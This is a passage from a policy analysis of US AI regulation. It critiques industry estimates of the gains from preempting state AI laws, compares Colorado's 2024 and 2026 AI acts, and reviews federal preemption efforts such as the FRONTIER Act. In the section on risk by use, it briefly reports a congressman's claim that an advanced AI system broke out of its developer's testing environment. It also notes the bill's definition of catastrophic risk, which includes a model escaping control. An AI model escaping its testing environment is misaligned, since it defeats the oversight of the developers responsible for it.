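To estimate the tax revenue, CCIA started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. It added up the extra output for each year from 2026, about $3.2 trillion in total, and took 17.3% of it, the usual federal share. CCIA credited the whole amount to preemption, which in effect assumes that AI will add nothing to economic output for ten years if states keep their AI laws.

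For federal contracts, CCIA made the much milder assumption that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20%. If AI's contribution to growth rose in proportion to adoption, preemption would account for one-sixth of the total (20 parts in 120), and the tax revenue attributed to it would fall from $561 billion to about $94 billion. CCIA did not support even the 20% figure with evidence from states with and without AI laws.

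The $39 billion estimate has the same weakness. CCIA multiplied a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by 20% to get 3%, and applied that to $1.3 trillion of professional services contracts. The calculation works only if an additional fifth of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If half of them already use it, a 20% increase in users would add only a tenth of the workforce, and the savings would be about $20 billion. If preemption doesn't change adoption, the entire $600 billion estimate falls to zero, because CCIA did not separately estimate the cost of complying with different state laws.

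Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had given an estimate of at most $269 billion. The later figure is more than twice as large, even though CCIA had switched to a more cautious growth forecast. This is mainly because the first calculation counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year, while the second let the gains build up. Neither calculation used a measure of how strict the state laws were.

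The Chamber published its own estimate in the same month. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) started from a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its 2024 law. Using a similar method, they estimated that under such requirements nationwide, the US could lose 92,000 jobs through lower AI investment by small businesses, and up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion through lower productivity. Colorado produces roughly 2% of US output, so national losses would be about 50 times the state's if the effects scaled proportionally.

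| Loss by 2030 | Colorado study | Scaled up 50 times | Chamber's national estimate (productivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40,000 | 2 million | Up to 713,000 |
| Output | $7 billion | $350 billion | $53.7 billion |

The national estimate is therefore much lower than the Colorado study implies. Part of the gap may be justified, because businesses can leave one state for another more easily than they can escape a national rule. But that would not explain why the gap is so much larger for output than for jobs. The Colorado figures imply $175,000 of lost output for each lost job, and the national ones only about $75,000. The investment estimate is also odd. Crenshaw and Richards attributed the 92,000 lost jobs to a 0.17% slowdown in small businesses' AI investment. At that rate, ending such investment would eliminate 54 million jobs, about a third of all US employment.

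These numbers are estimates of what would happen if Colorado's rules applied everywhere, though the Chamber presented them as the cost of the patchwork of state laws. A single federal law with the same requirements would presumably cost as much, so the estimate is an argument against strict duties, whichever government imposes them.

As some more direct evidence, Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of California's new rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business there, and reported that 65% of small businesses nationwide worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting AI laws. Neither figure isolates the extra cost of complying with several states' AI laws at once. NetChoice has asked the FTC to document conflicting state mandates and developers' compliance burdens in a report to Congress, which could begin to fill that gap.

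## Where the groups part: Colorado's law and federal preemption

Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before the first version took effect. The groups' reactions to the two versions show how far each group would accept legal duties for those uses. Their views on federal preemption show a different split, over how much state law Congress should displace.

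### The 2024 act

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in a system's results. Deployers had to assess high-risk systems, manage their risks and notify the people affected. Developers had to give deployers information about their systems and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. If a company followed the act's procedures, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

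BSA liked most of Colorado's bill. In a letter to a state senate committee, BSA (2024) praised it for focusing on high-risk uses, separating developers from deployers, and requiring impact assessments and risk management programs. BSA praised the same features in September, after the bill became law, in *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a presentation to a state task force.

But BSA wanted the law to cover fewer decisions. The bill applied to decisions about the "availability, cost, or terms" of things like jobs and loans, while BSA would have limited it to decisions about whether a person is eligible and gets the job or loan. A filter that rejects applicants would count under either definition, but a tool that sets a new employee's salary would probably count only under the bill's.

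BSA also asked legislators to delete the duty to report discrimination, arguing that one customer's discriminatory use of a system does not make other customers' uses discriminatory. This argument is reasonable if an employer misuses a sound hiring filter, but much weaker if the vendor's training data led the filter to prefer younger applicants, because every employer that bought it would want to know.

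CDT, the digital rights group, saw a loophole in SB 24-205 like the one in Workday's model bill, because the law applied only to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. CDT pointed out that a company that decided its tool was not a substantial factor would not have to disclose it, so applicants and regulators might never learn there was anything to challenge. CDT cited research showing that few companies were publishing the audits and notices required by New York City's AI hiring law, which has a similar limit.

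The other four groups were less favorable. The Chamber, CCIA and NetChoice criticized Colorado's act or bills resembling it. TechNet's proposed edits to Maryland's assessment duty were closer to BSA's position.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

On April 9, 2026, xAI, a NetChoice member, sued in federal court to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, as Andy Jung recounted for the Washington Legal Foundation. On April 27 the court issued a temporary restraining order (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Because the state had already agreed not to enforce the act, the order is weak evidence of whether the act was constitutional.

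Legislators were already working on a replacement, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The original act was due to take effect on June 30 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law is lighter in most respects. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the new duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights, so the impact assessment that BSA had praised seems to be gone. Holland & Knight (2026) found that the law makes allowances for hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools that already follow certain other rules.

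BSA nevertheless objected to the replacement more strongly than it had to the original. It said the bill widened the law's scope and could make developers liable for decisions outside their control. The complaint about scope is understandable, since the new law covers compensation as well as eligibility and applies to any tool that "materially influences" a decision. That standard is close to what CDT asked legislators for in 2024, which was to cover any use of AI that could change the outcome.

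The complaint about liability is harder to judge. Under the new law, both developers and deployers may be liable for discrimination. Holland & Knight reported that the law also voids contract clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts. For example, a hiring filter vendor's contract might require the employer to pay for any discrimination claim. If the filter is biased because of how the vendor trained it, the vendor can no longer pass that cost to the employer. But if the employer told the filter to favor recent graduates, the discriminatory act would seem to be the employer's.

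That is close to BSA's own principle that each company should be responsible for the risks it controls. BSA's objection is stronger in mixed cases, such as a filter that passes the vendor's tests but gives biased results for one employer's applicants. A court would have to decide whose act caused the harm, and the vendor could be sued over applicants it knew nothing about.

The difference between the two laws may also explain why BSA was more comfortable with the stricter one. An impact assessment has a fairly predictable cost, and under the 2024 act, doing the paperwork gave a company some protection in court. The replacement requires less paperwork but leaves vendors less certain about what they might owe. BSA's support for duties on high-risk uses therefore seems genuine, but it is for duties to follow a process and doesn't extend easily to liability for results.

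### Five attempts at a national rule

All five groups want a national AI law. Since mid-2025, Congress and the White House have made five main attempts to limit state AI laws. These attempts differ greatly in what they would displace, and only the first would clearly have blocked Colorado's rules on hiring.

| Measure | State laws it would displace | Colorado's hiring rules | Positions the groups took |
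|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (removed July 2025) | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | Blocked | Chamber, NetChoice and TechNet very probably in favor; CCIA argued for preemption |
| Executive order (December 2025) | None directly | Stand unless a court blocks them | Chamber, NetChoice and BSA welcomed it |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Those that impose "undue burdens", if Congress agrees | Unclear | Chamber, BSA and CCIA welcomed it; BSA wanted room for states |
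| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on AI model development, for three years | Employers' duties survive | BSA and TechNet called it a start |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk | Survive | TechNet welcomed the discussion without endorsing the bill |

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the moratorium would have replaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable with "essentially nothing".

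The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes the Chamber, NetChoice, TechNet, Google and Meta, but not BSA or CCIA. The list is undated and does not name the measure they supported. It very probably refers to the moratorium, because Cruz chaired the committee and the list includes Trump administration officials.

The two absences don't prove that BSA and CCIA were opposed. CCIA argued for preemption before the Senate vote, publishing the first of its two fiscal estimates in favor of it around May 2025. BSA's absence is more consistent with its later position that Congress should leave the states some room.

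Supporting the moratorium is hard to reconcile with wanting risk-based rules, because the moratorium would have treated a hiring filter and a spell-checker alike. Its supporters could answer that anti-discrimination laws would still have applied and that Congress could have added federal duties later. But the moratorium did not require Congress to add any, and the industry would have had less reason to ask for them once state laws were blocked.

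President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order could not displace state laws by itself, and agencies were slow to carry it out. By late June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws, which was due in March. Jung noted that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time.

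The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump for the order and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. BSA (2025) welcomed the order's emphasis on a national approach and its call for legislation. NetChoice also applauded the order.

In its March 20, 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also wanted Congress to preserve some state authority, as Biometric Update reported. The phrase "undue burdens" leaves it mostly unclear which state laws would be preempted. The Chamber would probably call Colorado's law an undue burden, and a civil rights group would disagree.

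The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) praised the framework as a way to prevent a "50-state patchwork". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework emphasized the urgency of American leadership in AI but warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might face legal challenges.

BSA also supports preemption, but a more limited form. In January, BSA (2026) urged Congress to "Preempt With Precision". In its response to the framework, *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026), it said this approach would produce a lasting bipartisan law that "still allows for appropriate state-level flexibility", but did not define that flexibility. BSA thus sides with the industry on preemption and differs from the Chamber mainly in accepting more openly that some state laws should survive.

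**The Great American AI Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this draft in early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) called it the latest of a growing number of AI frameworks in Congress. It would have preempted state laws specifically on developing AI models, but not laws of general application or laws on how companies deploy and use AI. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gave two examples from California. The draft would have displaced a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another law on watermarking AI-generated content.

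BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and asked to discuss its model definitions, thresholds and audits, but did not mention preemption. TechNet mentioned preemption and hoped the draft would lead to national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". But Anthropic, a TechNet member, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states, Jung reported.

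The draft met opposition in Congress even though it would have left in place most state rules on how AI is used. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, denounced any attempt to preempt the states.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office identifies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets.

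The bill text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) expressly lets states regulate deployers and users through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy laws. An employer in Colorado would still have to obey the state's rules on its hiring filter. The duties Colorado places on the filter's vendor would probably also survive, because they concern discrimination, which is outside the three areas where the bill would preempt state law.

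The FRONTIER Act would change almost nothing for most of the Chamber's members. A retailer that screens applicants in ten states would still have to follow ten sets of rules. The gains would go to the developers of the largest models, which are far more common among the members of NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet.

Those developers would also have substantial new duties, which may be why the trade groups were cautious. Trahan's office published praise from nine organizations in *What They're Saying*, and none of the five trade groups was among them. TechNet said it welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". In its policy principles, TechNet calls mandatory third-party audits premature, and the bill would require them.

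### Risk by use and risk by model

Obernolte's office called the FRONTIER Act a "risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Chamber's commission and BSA used nearly the same words, but they tied risk to what someone uses AI for, whereas the bill ties it to the scale of a model's training and then to the size of its developer.

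The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count of the arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before releasing it, and report serious safety incidents. The stricter duties depend on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous three years:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
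|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

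The two approaches give opposite results for the tools discussed earlier. Colorado's law would cover the hiring filter but, in most cases, not the spreadsheet assistant. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the filter if training it took 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold, even if it rejected many older applicants. If the assistant ran on a model above the threshold, the model's developer would have duties under the bill, even if people used the assistant only to add up travel expenses.

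BSA had rejected the second approach in its 2024 letter on Colorado's bill. It said that a section on general-purpose models in an early version was "not risk-based" because the section singled out a kind of technology instead of particular uses. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act isn't risk-based either. The commission's principle of neutrality similarly calls for laws about what AI does, regardless of the technology.

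Regulating AI by use works well when the harm depends on a decision about a particular person, but badly when a model could do harm before anyone has chosen a use for it. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. No employer or bank was using the system for a consequential decision, so a law like Colorado's would not have applied. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act covers developers' internal use of their models.

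However, training scale is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained more efficiently could be as capable as a larger one and stay under the threshold. The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, though the power to lower it seems more useful if smaller models are becoming more capable.

A group can therefore support one kind of risk-based law and oppose the other without contradicting itself. TechNet says the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks from AI, but considers new anti-bias duties in hiring and lending unnecessary. BSA started from the opposite position but seems to have moved. Two years after criticizing Colorado's section on general-purpose models, it called a federal draft on frontier models a "strong basis" for further work. OpenAI had joined BSA in the meantime, which may have given BSA more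 reason to help write such rules. BSA's statement politely welcomed a first draft, but fell well short of endorsing it.

### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from going beyond federal requirements in the three areas it covers. For catastrophic risk, states could not add duties even for smaller developers that the federal duties would not cover. The bill has made no recorded progress since the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

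On November 19, Trahan released a new summary that makes the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reported. Trahan had not yet released the full text. Democrats will control the House from January, so a version closer to Trahan's is more likely to advance than the original.

Making the federal rules a floor would remove most of what industry hoped to gain from preemption, because it would mostly relieve companies of the state duties that burden them least. The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. If a state required a report within 24 hours, a developer could ignore that deadline under the original bill but would have to meet it under a floor. If the state allowed a week, the floor would displace its deadline, but the developer would already meet it by obeying federal law.

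Developers might still benefit from common federal definitions, and states might write fewer laws if they thought federal duties were strict enough. But there could be disputes over which laws count as more protective. An Illinois audit might examine different things from a federal one without being clearly stricter, and a developer might have to undergo both until a court decided.

It is unclear whether CCIA would accept a floor, and the other groups face the same choice. Under the July bill, frontier developers would have accepted outside audits and possible emergency orders in exchange for a single set of rules on catastrophic risk. With a floor, they would still face the audits and possible emergency orders, along with any stricter rules that California, New York or Illinois kept.
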